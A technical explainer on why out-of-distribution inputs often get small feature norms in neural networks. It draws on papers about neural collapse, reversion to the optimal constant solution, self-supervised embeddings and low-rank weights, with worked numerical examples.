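# Feature norm and out-of-distribution inputs: why unfamiliar inputs often land near the origin of feature space, and when they do not

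## What is a feature norm, and what does it mean to lie near the origin?

A neural network that classifies images first passes the image through a stack of layers that turn it into a list of numbers, called the feature vector. A final linear layer then turns that list into one score per class. The feature norm is the length of the feature vector, or its distance from the origin, the point where every number is zero.

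That length matters because it often differs between inputs that resemble the training data and inputs that do not. A classifier with ten classes has to give one of its ten labels to every input, even a picture that belongs to none of them, so an easily computed sign that an input is unfamiliar would be useful. A short feature vector looks like such a sign. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, rotated handwritten digits and added noise to small photographs, and the features in the later layers of their networks shrank as the distortion grew. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, call the tendency well established and build a detector partly on it.

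Unfamiliar inputs do not always land near the origin. In *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022), Yu, Shin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. Unfamiliar images strongly activated the network's last block of layers, and the feature norm in that block did not separate them well from familiar images.

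### From feature vector to probabilities

Write $h$ for the feature vector, the activations of the last hidden layer (many papers say "penultimate features"). It has 512 entries in a ResNet-18 and 768 in ViT-B, a common image transformer. The final layer holds a weight vector $w_c$ and a bias $b_c$ for each class $c$. The score of a class, its logit, is

$$z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c,$$

or $Wh + b$ for all classes at once, and the network's label is the class with the largest logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the softmax function exponentiates each one and divides by the sum:

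$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

The L2 norm of $h$ is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The L1 norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values. The vector (3, 4) has L2 norm 5 and L1 norm 7, while (5, 0) has 5 under both, so for the same L2 norm, the L1 norm is larger when the length is spread over many entries. "Feature norm" means L2 unless someone specifies L1, as Liu and Qin do for their detector.

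The norm gets into the logits through the dot product. Leaving out the bias, Yu and colleagues write each logit as

$$z_c = \|h\| \, \|w_c\| \cos\theta_c,$$

where $\theta_c$ is the angle between the feature vector and the weight vector of class $c$. The direction of $h$ fixes the cosines, and its norm multiplies all of them by the same amount.

Take three classes, weight vectors of length 1, no bias, and an input whose feature vector has cosines 0.8, 0.1 and −0.2 with the three weights. Now keep the direction and change only the length:

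| Feature norm | Logits | Softmax probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4, 0.5, −1 | 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.8, 0.1, −0.2 | 0.54, 0.27, 0.20 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

Changing only the norm affects the confidence but not the label, as long as the norm stays above zero, because multiplying all logits by the same positive number cannot reorder them. At the origin, the vector has no direction, and the output is an exact three-way tie.

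A bias changes that end point. At $h = 0$ the logits are just $b$, so the output is softmax($b$), whatever the input was. Suppose softmax($b$) is (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), and keep the same cosines. At norm 5 the network still picks class 1, with probability 0.90. At norm 1 it picks class 3 with probability 0.56, and at the origin it picks class 3 with probability 0.70. So with lopsided biases the top probability can rise as the vector shrinks, and a short vector doesn't always mean low confidence.

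Kang and colleagues examined the output of their digit and CIFAR-10 networks when the signal in a late layer is zero and only the constants remain. This output was close to the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimises the training loss when the network ignores its input. For a classifier, that solution is the class frequencies, which are a tenth for each class of CIFAR-10 because its classes are balanced.

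A feature norm has no fixed unit. If you double every feature and halve every weight in the final layer, the logits don't change. A norm of 5 in one network therefore can't be compared directly with a norm of 5 in another, and "near the origin" has to mean that the norm is small compared with those of familiar inputs in the same network. For this reason, Kang and colleagues plot the average squared norm for distorted inputs divided by the average for inputs like the training data.

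### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

In-distribution (ID), or familiar, inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD), or unfamiliar, inputs come from a different one. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detecting OOD inputs, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) note that earlier work had not formally defined OOD. They define a distribution as OOD, roughly, if nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none. For example, a photograph of a car is OOD for an animal classifier.

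Papers differ in what they count as OOD. Liu and Qin consider only images of classes absent from training. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry image of a dog as familiar because the correct label is still "dog", while Kang and colleagues count rotated digits as OOD even though a rotated six is still a six. The feature norm literature covers both distorted images of known classes and clean images of unknown ones, and results about the first may not carry over to the second.

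Unfamiliar inputs are called near-OOD if they closely resemble the training data and far-OOD if they plainly do not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues put two other collections of object photographs, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, in the near group. Their far group contains handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), textures and photographs of places. Because ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied, they found no clear way to divide its test sets by content, and instead sorted them by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" on ImageNet therefore partly means "hard to detect", so worse detector performance on that group is expected.

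### Scores, thresholds and how to grade them

A detector reduces each input to one number, the detection score, and compares it with a threshold. At or above the threshold it accepts the input as familiar, and below it rejects the input. The feature norm can itself be the score. The usual competitors use the logits:

- MSP (maximum softmax probability) is the largest softmax probability.
- MaxLogit is the largest logit.
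- Energy is the log of the summed exponentials of the logits.

In the three-class example without bias, as the norm falls from 5 to 1 to 0, MSP decreases from 0.96 to 0.54 to 0.33, MaxLogit from 4 to 0.8 to 0, and energy from 4.04 to 1.42 to 1.10 (the log of 3). All three scores depend on the norm to some degree.

The standard metric for a detector is AUROC, the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. Say the score is the norm, and three familiar images have norms 9, 7 and 4 while two unfamiliar images have norms 5 and 3. The familiar image has the larger norm in five of the six pairs (all but 4 against 5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Chance is 50%, and a value well below that means the ranking is reversed, with unfamiliar inputs tending to have longer feature vectors than familiar ones.

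FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, so lower is better. Suppose one of twenty familiar images has norm 4 and the other nineteen have norms of 6 or more. A threshold of 6 accepts nineteen of the twenty, which is 95%. If ten unfamiliar images have norms 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 7, 8 and 9, the same threshold accepts three of them, so FPR95 is 30%.

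AUROC and FPR95 can give quite different impressions of the same detector. In *NECO*, Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues (2023) ran MSP on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set. The AUROC was about 85%, which sounds decent, but the FPR95 was about 67%, meaning that the threshold that keeps 95% of familiar images also let through about two thirds of the unfamiliar ones.

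FPR95 measures different things depending on which class of input a paper counts as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts familiar inputs as positive, which gives the FPR95 just described. Zhang and colleagues count unfamiliar inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of *familiar* inputs that the detector wrongly rejects while catching 95% of the unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the same under both conventions, provided the score changes sign along with the labels.

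Far-OOD inputs are not always easier to detect than near-OOD inputs. In one benchmark on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, MSP has an AUROC of 80.3% on the near group and 77.8% on the far group.

### Neural collapse

Much of the theory about feature norms leans on a regularity that Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found by continuing to train classifiers after the training error had already reached zero. They used three families of convolutional network on seven image datasets. Let a class mean be the average feature vector of one class's training images, and the global mean the average over all training images. As training goes on:

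1. The feature vectors of each class gather at their class mean.
2. The class means, once you subtract the global mean, approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
3. The weight vectors of the final layer line up with these centred class means, up to scale.
4. The classifier ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest.

The arrangement in the second point is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two centred means tends to $-1/(C-1)$, which gives an angle of 120 degrees for three classes, about 96 for ten, and just over 90 for a thousand. This arrangement needs at least $C-1$ dimensions, and Kim and Yoon (2026) point out in *MahaVar* that ViT-B's 768 feature dimensions are too few for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

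Neural collapse describes training images in the limit of long training. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that collapse did not appear on the test images of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, even though those images were familiar. The four properties do not directly describe unfamiliar inputs. They require the centred means to be equally long, but the length itself depends on how one trains the network.

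### The origin, the global mean and the orthogonal directions

Neural collapse is described relative to the global mean, while the feature norm is the distance from the origin, and in most networks these are different points. Many convolutional networks apply the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, just before they produce $h$. No entry of $h$ can then be negative, so the global mean, which is the average over all training images, is at the origin only if every feature vector is.

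Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) derive this for a two-layer ReLU network in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*. They assume that inputs correlate positively within a class and negatively between classes. Under that strong assumption, plus some conditions on the initial weights, the class means end up at right angles to one another, and the simplex appears only after one subtracts the global mean.

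People also describe features at right angles to all the class means as "near the origin", though they can be far from it. An invented example shows the difference. Let $h$ have four entries, and let the three class means be (6, 0, 0, 0), (0, 6, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 6, 0). The global mean is (2, 2, 2, 0). Subtracting it gives the centred means (4, −2, −2, 0), (−2, 4, −2, 0) and (−2, −2, 4, 0), which are at 120 degrees to each other, as neural collapse requires. The final layer has unit-length weight vectors along these centred means and no bias.

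| Where the input lands | Feature vector | Norm | Distance from global mean | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of class 1 | (6, 0, 0, 0) | 6 | 4.90 | 0.999 |
| Origin | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 3.46 | 1/3 |
| Global mean | (2, 2, 2, 0) | 3.46 | 0 | 1/3 |
| At right angles to every class mean | (0, 0, 0, 9) | 9 | 9.64 | 1/3 |

The softmax output is the same in the last three rows. Their norms differ, but a detector that scores inputs by norm would rank (0, 0, 0, 9) as *more* familiar than a perfect member of class 1. A vector can be orthogonal to everything the network learned and still have any length.

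ReLU limits this somewhat. If no entry can be negative, a vector orthogonal to every class mean can be nonzero only in entries that were zero for every training image, like the fourth entry above. So if each entry responds to at least one training image, the origin is the only point exactly orthogonal to all class means. Near-orthogonality is a much weaker condition, and the limit doesn't apply to networks whose features can be negative, such as ViT.

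Unfamiliar features can be nearly orthogonal to familiar ones, or appear near the origin of a plot, without having a small norm. Ben Ammar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a ViT on CIFAR-10 and found that the cosine between the average feature vector of unfamiliar images (CIFAR-100 and SVHN) and each class mean moved towards zero during training. In their plots of the ViT, unfamiliar images lie around the origin, but the plots show only the two directions along which familiar features vary most. Similarly, a plot of the first two coordinates would place the vector (0, 0, 0, 9) at the origin, although its length is 9. Their score measures direction by dividing the length of a feature vector's projection onto the main familiar directions by the length of the whole vector. For transformers, they then multiply the result by MaxLogit.

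Liu and Qin's score uses both reference points. One term takes the angle between the predicted class's weight vector and $h$ minus the global mean, and the other adds the L1 norm of $h$, measured from the origin. They justify the second term by arguing that class means that spread out into a simplex must lie far from the origin. That step seems loose to me, because the simplex fixes distances from the global mean but not how far the whole arrangement is from the origin.

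*ViM* goes the other way and moves the origin.

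## In which networks do unfamiliar inputs get smaller feature norms?

Researchers have seen unfamiliar inputs get smaller feature norms in classifiers trained on labelled images, in networks tested on a new style of image, and in networks trained without labels. Dhamija, Günther and Boult reported this early, for small digit classifiers, in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018). Later researchers measured various quantities, some of them other than the norm of the penultimate features.

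### Classifiers trained with labels

Like *ViM*, *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) measures distance from a point other than the origin. Huang and colleagues observed that the features of unfamiliar inputs gather around a single point, which they call the feature space singularity. They found this point by averaging the trained network's feature vectors for images of random noise. An input's score is the distance between its feature vector and that average.

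Under this definition, the point need not be the origin. ReLU features are never negative, so their average over noise images, like the global mean, is zero only if every feature vector in the average is zero. Suppose the average is (3, 3). An unfamiliar input at (3.2, 2.9) is only 0.2 away from it but has norm 4.3, while a familiar input at (4, 0.5) is 2.7 away and has norm 4.0. Choosing the input closer to the average correctly identifies the unfamiliar one, but choosing the input with the smaller norm does not.

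Huang and colleagues explain the gathering by what happens during training. A network with random weights gives nearly the same feature vector to every input. Each training step then moves the feature vector of an input $x$ by an amount that depends on

$$\Theta(x, x_m) = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial \theta} \frac{\partial F(x_m)}{\partial \theta}^{\top},$$

where $F$ maps an input to its features, $\theta$ are the weights and $x_m$ is a training image. This product is large when the weight changes that move the features of $x_m$ also move those of $x$. Inputs unlike any training image hardly move, so they stay near the common starting point. They end up with small norms only if that starting point was itself near the origin.

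With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers (SVHN) as the unfamiliar images, the distance score had an AUROC of 99.5%, against 89.9% for MSP. With a ResNeXt-50 trained on 2.9 million web photographs of celebrities and tested on lower-quality video stills of faces, the figures were 86.7% and 60.0%. These results overstate how well the plain distance works, because Huang and colleagues combined the distances from all layers, using weights fitted on validation images that included the unfamiliar dataset, and perturbed each test image to widen the gap. The scores support the claim that unfamiliar features gather somewhere, but they don't show that those features have small norms.

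Images of known classes can also get short feature vectors when the style of the image changes. Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Larger Norm More Transferable*, studied domain adaptation, where a network learns from labelled images of one kind (the source) and must then classify unlabelled images of another kind (the target). In one test, the source is 152,397 computer renderings of objects and the target is 55,388 real photographs of the same twelve categories. They trained a network on source images alone, giving it a last hidden layer of only two units so that the features could be plotted directly. In the plot, target images cluster near the origin, while source images extend much further out.

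Xu and colleagues then tested whether the small norms cause the errors on target images, or whether any mismatch in norm between the two domains would do the same harm. They added a penalty that pulls the average norm of both domains towards a shared value $R$. If only the mismatch mattered, every $R$ should help equally, but accuracy rose with $R$ until large values made training unstable. A second version, which lengthens each image's feature vector slightly at each training step, was more accurate. On the renderings-to-photographs task with a ResNet-101, it raised the average accuracy per class from 52.4% without adaptation to 76.1%.

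This is weaker evidence about cause than it looks. Ignoring the bias, a change in a feature vector's length alone cannot change the predicted label, so the gain must come from vectors that changed direction as well as grew. The penalty also uses the unlabelled target images in training, so by the end they are no longer entirely new to the network.

In person search, the gap in feature norm is there by design. The task is to find a given person in a collection of scene photographs, so a system has to detect people and then tell them apart. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Norm-Aware Embedding for Efficient Person Search*, split the feature vector into its norm, which they use for detection, and its angle, which they use for identity. They tested this on two datasets, CUHK-SYSU and PRW, and report results comparable to systems that detect and identify people in separate steps. A single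 vector can therefore encode detection in its length and identity in its direction. But the norm separates people from background here because the training objective requires it, so the result is not evidence that the gap arises without such an objective.

### Networks trained without labels

Many self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled images, use a loss that ignores vector length. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image by cropping and recolouring it, then trains the network to give the copies vectors that point in similar directions and different images vectors that point in different directions. SimSiam trains only for similarity between the copies. Both methods compare vectors by cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on their length. These vectors, called embeddings, come from a few extra layers on top of the main network, so their norms are not the norms of penultimate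 features.

Even so, the length of an embedding depends on how familiar the input is. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR on unlabelled CIFAR-10 and found that CIFAR-100 images got shorter embeddings than CIFAR-10 images. They built the norm into their detection score,

$$s(x) = \max_m \cos\big(z(x), z(x_m)\big) \cdot \|z(x)\|,$$

where $z(x)$ is the embedding of the input and $z(x_m)$ that of a training image. An input scores high if it points the same way as some training image and has a long embedding.

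Tack and colleagues also tested each factor separately. They trained a network on one class at a time, treated the other classes as unfamiliar, and averaged the AUROC over classes:

| Dataset | Cosine only | Norm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 92.7% | 93.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (20 broad classes) | 86.6% | 87.7% | 88.8% |
| ImageNet-30 | 83.2% | 88.6% | 89.3% |

The norm alone beats the cosine alone on all three and comes within about a point of the full score. The training helped, since Tack and colleagues used their own loss, which also teaches the network to tell rotated copies of an image from upright ones.

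A crude property of the pixels seems unlikely to explain the difference in feature norm between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Tack and colleagues tried a score that uses only the smoothness of an image. It separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 85.9%, but from CIFAR-100 with only 52.1%, which is close to chance.

Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) give the fullest study of these norms in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning*. They trained ResNet-50 networks with SimCLR and SimSiam on CIFAR-10 for 512 epochs (passes through the data), and divided every norm by the average for the training images. Test images from CIFAR-10 had slightly smaller norms than training images, and CIFAR-100 images had substantially smaller ones. The ordering was the same when they trained on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar dataset. They describe the norms as falling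 progressively with distance from the training data, but they compared only three groups: training images, new images from the same dataset, and images from one other, rather similar dataset.

They then looked at familiar images alone. They sorted embeddings by norm into twenty bins and labelled each image by a vote among its nearest neighbours in embedding space (k-NN). Accuracy rose steadily with the norm on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. They also had about 50 human labels for each CIFAR-10 test image, and people agreed more often about the images with longer embeddings. The images with the shortest embeddings are hard to recognise by eye. A detector that rejects short embeddings would therefore reject some unusual pictures of cats and trucks along with the unfamiliar images.

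### Why length appears in a loss that ignores it

Draganov and colleagues trace the growth of embeddings to the geometry of cosine similarity. Let $\phi$ be the angle between the embeddings of two copies of an image, and $\gamma$ the learning rate. A gradient step moves the embedding $z$ at right angles to itself, by a distance $\gamma \sin\phi / \|z\|$. By Pythagoras, the new norm satisfies

$$\|z'\|^2 = \|z\|^2 + \frac{\gamma^2 \sin^2\phi}{\|z\|^2},$$

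so it can never be smaller than the old one. With norm 2, an angle of 30 degrees and $\gamma = 1$, the step has length 0.25 and the norm grows to 2.016. Embeddings that get more updates should grow longer, so Draganov and colleagues expect common kinds of input to have the largest norms.

In a simulation with 4,000 points in four clusters and a two-layer network, embeddings in crowded regions tended to have larger norms, and no embedding in the densest regions had one of the smallest norms. When one cluster supplied about half the data, the next a quarter and so on, the more frequent clusters had larger average norms. If real networks behave the same way, an input from a rare but familiar class could look unfamiliar.

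Tack and colleagues had guessed at a different cause. If two embeddings get longer but stay the same distance apart, the angle between them shrinks. For example, two vectors of length 5 that lie 2 apart form an angle of 23 degrees, and at length 10 the angle is about 11 degrees. In their view, lengthening the embeddings is an easy way to lower the loss, whereas Draganov and colleagues see it as a side effect of taking steps of finite size. The norm measurements are consistent with both explanations.

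The inference from "frequent inputs get long embeddings" to "unfamiliar inputs get short ones" is also less certain than the formula. The formula describes embeddings that move freely, but a real network produces all its embeddings from the same weights, and an unfamiliar input gets no updates of its own. Draganov and colleagues found that SimSiam's embeddings can shrink even without weight decay, which the formula alone rules out, and they attribute this to the shared weights. They leave open what bound, if any, links an embedding's norm to its distance from the training data.

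The same geometry slows training. For two embeddings of norm $\rho$, one step raises their cosine similarity by less than $2\gamma \sin^2\phi / \rho^2$, so doubling the norm divides this bound by four. Draganov and colleagues divided all the initial weights by a constant so that the embeddings would start with small norms. After 500 epochs on ImageNet-100, this raised k-NN accuracy from 62.0% to 67.2% for SimSiam and from 59.4% to 60.9% for SimCLR. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which each class has a third fewer images than the one before, SimSiam's accuracy rose from 47.0% to 61.7%. These experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether the gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 norms remains when the initial weights are smaller.

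### What the cases have in common

| Source | Network and training | Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Classifier with a two-unit feature layer, trained on source images only | Source images | Same classes in another style | Much smaller norms, in a plot |
| Huang and colleagues | ResNet-34, labels | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | AUROC 99.5%, for distance from the noise average |
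| Huang and colleagues | ResNeXt-50, labels | Celebrity photographs | Video stills of faces | AUROC 86.7%, same score |
| Chen and colleagues | Person search network, norm trained for detection | People | Background | Built in by training |
| Tack and colleagues | ResNet-18, SimCLR, no labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Smaller norms, in a histogram |
| Tack and colleagues | ResNet-18, CSI loss | One CIFAR-10 class | The other nine | AUROC 92.7%, norm alone |
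| Draganov and colleagues | ResNet-50, SimCLR and SimSiam, no labels | CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | The other of the two | Substantially smaller norms |

Apart from the person search system, the networks are small by current standards. ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50 have about 25 million weights each, and none of the image networks is a transformer.

Most of these networks also started from random weights. Huang and colleagues' explanation depends on this, because it requires all inputs to start with nearly the same features. A network pretrained on ImageNet already gives different images different features. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks in their accuracy tests, but they measured norms in layers on top of the pretrained part, so their results provide little evidence about the features that pretraining itself produces.

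The distance between familiar and unfamiliar data varies more. For a CIFAR-10 network, SVHN is far-OOD and CIFAR-100 is near-OOD. The best evidence for a gap in plain norms therefore comes from a fairly hard pair of datasets, but it is only one pair of small-image collections, and the norms were measured at layers that an ordinary classifier doesn't have. Yu and colleagues got the contrary result with the same architecture and familiar images as the SimCLR network of Tack and colleagues, so network size and the choice of training images can't determine whether the gap appears.

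## Why would a trained network shrink the features of unfamiliar inputs?

Kang and colleagues treat short feature vectors as part of a wider pattern. They argue that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's output drifts towards a fixed value, usually close to the optimal constant solution (OCS). They claim this "reversion to the OCS" only for high-dimensional inputs such as images and text. They attribute it to shrinking features, because once little of the input's signal reaches the last layers, the constants built into the network determine the output.

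### What the optimal constant solution is

For $N$ training examples with labels $y_i$ and a loss function $\ell$, the OCS is

$$f^* = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \ell(f, y_i),$$

where $f$ is one output used for every example. It depends on the loss:

- Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is the negative log of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Its OCS is the class frequencies.
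- Squared error has the average label as its OCS.
- The Gaussian likelihood loss suits networks that predict a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each input. It equals $\log s^2 + (y-\mu)^2/s^2$, and its OCS is the average label together with the standard deviation of all the labels.

Suppose the labels are the digits 0 to 9, each equally common, and the network predicts the digit as a number. The OCS is then 4.5 under squared error, and a mean of 4.5 with a standard deviation of 2.87 under the Gaussian loss.

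### Do outputs drift towards it?

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested each on altered or shifted versions of its data:

| Training data | Network | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | Images with noise, blur and other corruptions |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | ResNet-50 | Sketches and artistic renditions |
| OfficeHome, product pictures | ResNet-50 | Photographs, clip art and art of the same objects |
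| BREEDS living-17 and non-living-26 | ResNet-18 | Other subclasses of the same classes |
| Amazon reviews | DistilBERT, a small language model | Reviews by other users |
| Skin lesion images | ResNet-34 | Patients from other countries |
| UTKFace, faces labelled with age | VGG-style network | Blurred faces |

They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a separate classifier to distinguish its inputs from the training inputs. For images, this was a linear classifier on the features of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The OOD score is the average probability that the classifier gives to the right answer on the test set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish the two sets, and 1 means it always can.

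They then measured how far the outputs were from the OCS. For squared error, they used the mean squared difference. For the other two losses, they used the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. With ten balanced classes, a completely certain prediction has a KL divergence of 2.30 from the OCS, and a prediction spread evenly over the classes has a divergence of 0.

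Kang and colleagues found that as the OOD score rose, the outputs moved closer to the optimal constant solution (OCS), fairly consistently across losses, architectures and types of shift. They also report exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to fool the network.

The trend covers only inputs from classes the network had learned. Selection may also explain part of the Amazon result. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the network got wrong, and networks tend to be less confident about their mistakes even on familiar data. A high OOD score also doesn't always mean that the inputs are difficult. Kang and colleagues point out that a test set made up of a single kind of training image would get a high score, although the network should handle it well.

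Experiments with a Gaussian loss favor reversion to the OCS over the simpler explanation that unfamiliar inputs make all outputs smaller. The two explanations are hard to separate for a classifier with balanced classes, because logits of zero give equal probabilities, which is exactly the OCS. Kang and colleagues trained networks with a Gaussian loss on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tested them on rotated sixes and noisy automobiles. The predicted variance grew as the distortion increased, as reversion to the OCS requires, whereas shrinking outputs would have given a smaller variance.

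That argument depends on how the network encodes the standard deviation $s$. Some Gaussian networks output $\log s$, so an output of zero means $s = 1$, which can be larger than the value for familiar inputs. Shrinkage alone could then raise the variance a little, but it couldn't take $s$ past 1, and the OCS for digit labels has $s = 2.87$.

### How the signal fades from layer to layer

A typical layer $i$ takes in features $\phi_i$ and computes $\text{ReLU}(W_i\phi_i + b_i)$. The weight matrix $W_i$ multiplies features that depend on the input, while the bias $b_i$ is the same for every input.

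A weight matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions, called its right singular vectors, and it scales the part of a vector that lies along each one by a separate factor, the singular value. In a low-rank matrix only a few singular values are above zero, so the matrix passes on the part of a feature vector that lies along those few directions and erases the rest.

Kang and colleagues propose that training leaves each weight matrix with a small number of strong directions, and that the features of training images lie mostly along them. The features of an unfamiliar image line up less well with these directions, so $W_i\phi_i$ is shorter. Later layers shrink the signal further, until the biases outweigh it. The output is then roughly what the biases alone would produce, which is close to the OCS.

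They checked this on a four-layer network for MNIST and a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, measuring the average of $\|W_i\phi_i\|^2$ relative to its value for familiar images. In the later layers this ratio consistently fell as the distortion grew, and it fell further as the features passed through more layers.

At one layer they also measured alignment. They took the strongest singular vectors of the weight matrix as the columns of a matrix $V$ and computed

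$$\frac{\|\phi^\top V V^\top\|^2}{\|\phi\|^2},$$

the share of the squared feature length that lies along those directions. For the vector (3, 4) and a single strong direction along the first axis, this is 9/25, or 0.36. The share went down as the distortion went up.

The trends were similar in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and tested on sketches and renditions. They were also similar in the MNIST network and in AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, whether the networks had batch normalisation, layer normalisation or no normalisation layers. Normalisation layers rescale the activations inside a network, so the pattern isn't an artefact of one way of rescaling.

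For a single layer, the link between alignment and length is arithmetic. The plots don't show how much of the total drop comes from misalignment at each layer and how much comes from the layer's input already being short.

A small $W_i\phi_i$ does not guarantee a small feature vector, because the layer also adds a bias $b$. If the signal entering the last hidden layer were zero, the feature vector would be $\text{ReLU}(b)$. For $b = (2, -1, 3)$, this is $(2, 0, 3)$, whose norm is 3.6. The mechanism therefore predicts that unfamiliar inputs gather around $\text{ReLU}(b)$, which is the origin only if none of the biases is positive. This prediction fits the gathering point that Huang and colleagues found at least as well as it fits the origin.

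### One rank-one layer, then several

The simplest low-rank matrix has rank one. Let $W = 1.5\,uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors of length 1. This layer measures how far a feature vector extends along $v$, multiplies the result by 1.5 and sends it out along $u$. Take two feature vectors of length 10:

- The familiar one has a cosine of 0.9 with $v$, so its output has length 1.5 × 10 × 0.9 = 13.5.
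- The unfamiliar one has a cosine of 0.2 with $v$, so its output has length 1.5 × 10 × 0.2 = 3.

The two vectors went in equally long, and the unfamiliar one comes out less than a quarter as long as the other.

But a second rank-one layer can't increase the ratio between the two lengths. Both outputs point along $u$, so the next layer multiplies both by the same number. If that number is 1.2, the lengths become 16.2 and 3.6, and the ratio is still 4.5. ReLU doesn't change the ratio either, because ReLU($3u$) is 3 times ReLU($u$). In a chain of exactly rank-one layers without biases, the unfamiliar vector shrinks relative to the familiar one only at the first layer.

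Kang and colleagues measured a relative length that kept falling, so their networks must differ from this picture. Negative biases are one way to produce that fall. Suppose each layer multiplies the signal by 1.5 and then subtracts 2 before the ReLU. In the first layer, the subtraction takes the familiar signal from 13.5 to 11.5 and the unfamiliar one from 3 to 1. At the next layer they become 17.25 − 2 = 15.25 and 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. Later layers then receive no signal from the unfamiliar input, so their output depends only on their own constants.

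A rank above one can also do it, up to a point. Say each layer multiplies the component along $v$ by 1.5 and the rest by 0.3, without rotating anything. The two vectors of length 10 then have these lengths:

| After | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar ÷ familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 13.6 | 4.2 | 0.31 |
| Layer 2 | 20.3 | 4.6 | 0.23 |
| Layer 3 | 30.4 | 6.8 | 0.22 |

The gap widens for a layer or two and then stops at 0.2/0.9, because the weak component has nearly gone. For the fall to continue, each layer has to discard something the previous one let through. This can happen in a real network because ReLU changes the directions of vectors between layers, but only if the rank is high enough for those directions to differ. Very low rank gives a strong filter that acts once, while moderate rank gives weaker filters that can act repeatedly.

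### How low is the rank of real weights?

Few trained matrices have singular values of exactly zero, so researchers use softer measures of rank. One is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. A matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has rank 2, but its stable rank is (9 + 1)/9, or about 1.1.

The theoretical case that Kang and colleagues make comes from Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022), in *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*. Their argument compares networks of different depth. Suppose a network with $k$ layers can separate two classes, with the root of the summed squared weights in each layer at most $B$. Then a deeper network can do the same job with smaller weights in each layer. Yet its layers must still stretch the input enough to separate the classes, so its small weights have to concentrate their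 stretching in few directions. For a network of depth $k'$ that separates the classes with the smallest possible total weight, the ratio between the largest singular value and the root of the summed squares, averaged over layers, is at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\left(\frac{\sqrt 2}{B}\right)^{k/k'}\sqrt{\frac{k'}{k'+1}}.$$

Suppose a three-layer network with $B = 10$ can fit the data. The formula then gives 0.51 for a 20-layer network, which corresponds to a stable rank of 3.8, and 0.66 for a 100-layer network, which corresponds to 2.3. Even for deeper networks, it cannot guarantee a stable rank below 2. The guarantee also covers only the average across layers, so individual layers can have a much higher rank. And it assumes the smallest possible weights, while gradient descent on these losses is only known to head toward a stationary point of the weight-minimization problem, which may not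 be the best solution.

Timor and colleagues also proved that training doesn't always reduce the rank. They studied two-layer ReLU networks with two units per layer, fitted with squared error to two data points more than 90 degrees apart. A rank-one first layer can fit such data perfectly, but gradient descent with tiny steps from small initial weights ends up with rank two. They ran the experiment 288 times. The loss became negligible in 79 runs, and the stable rank wasn't close to one in any of them. These networks are tiny and classifiers don't usually use squared error, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume low rank in general.

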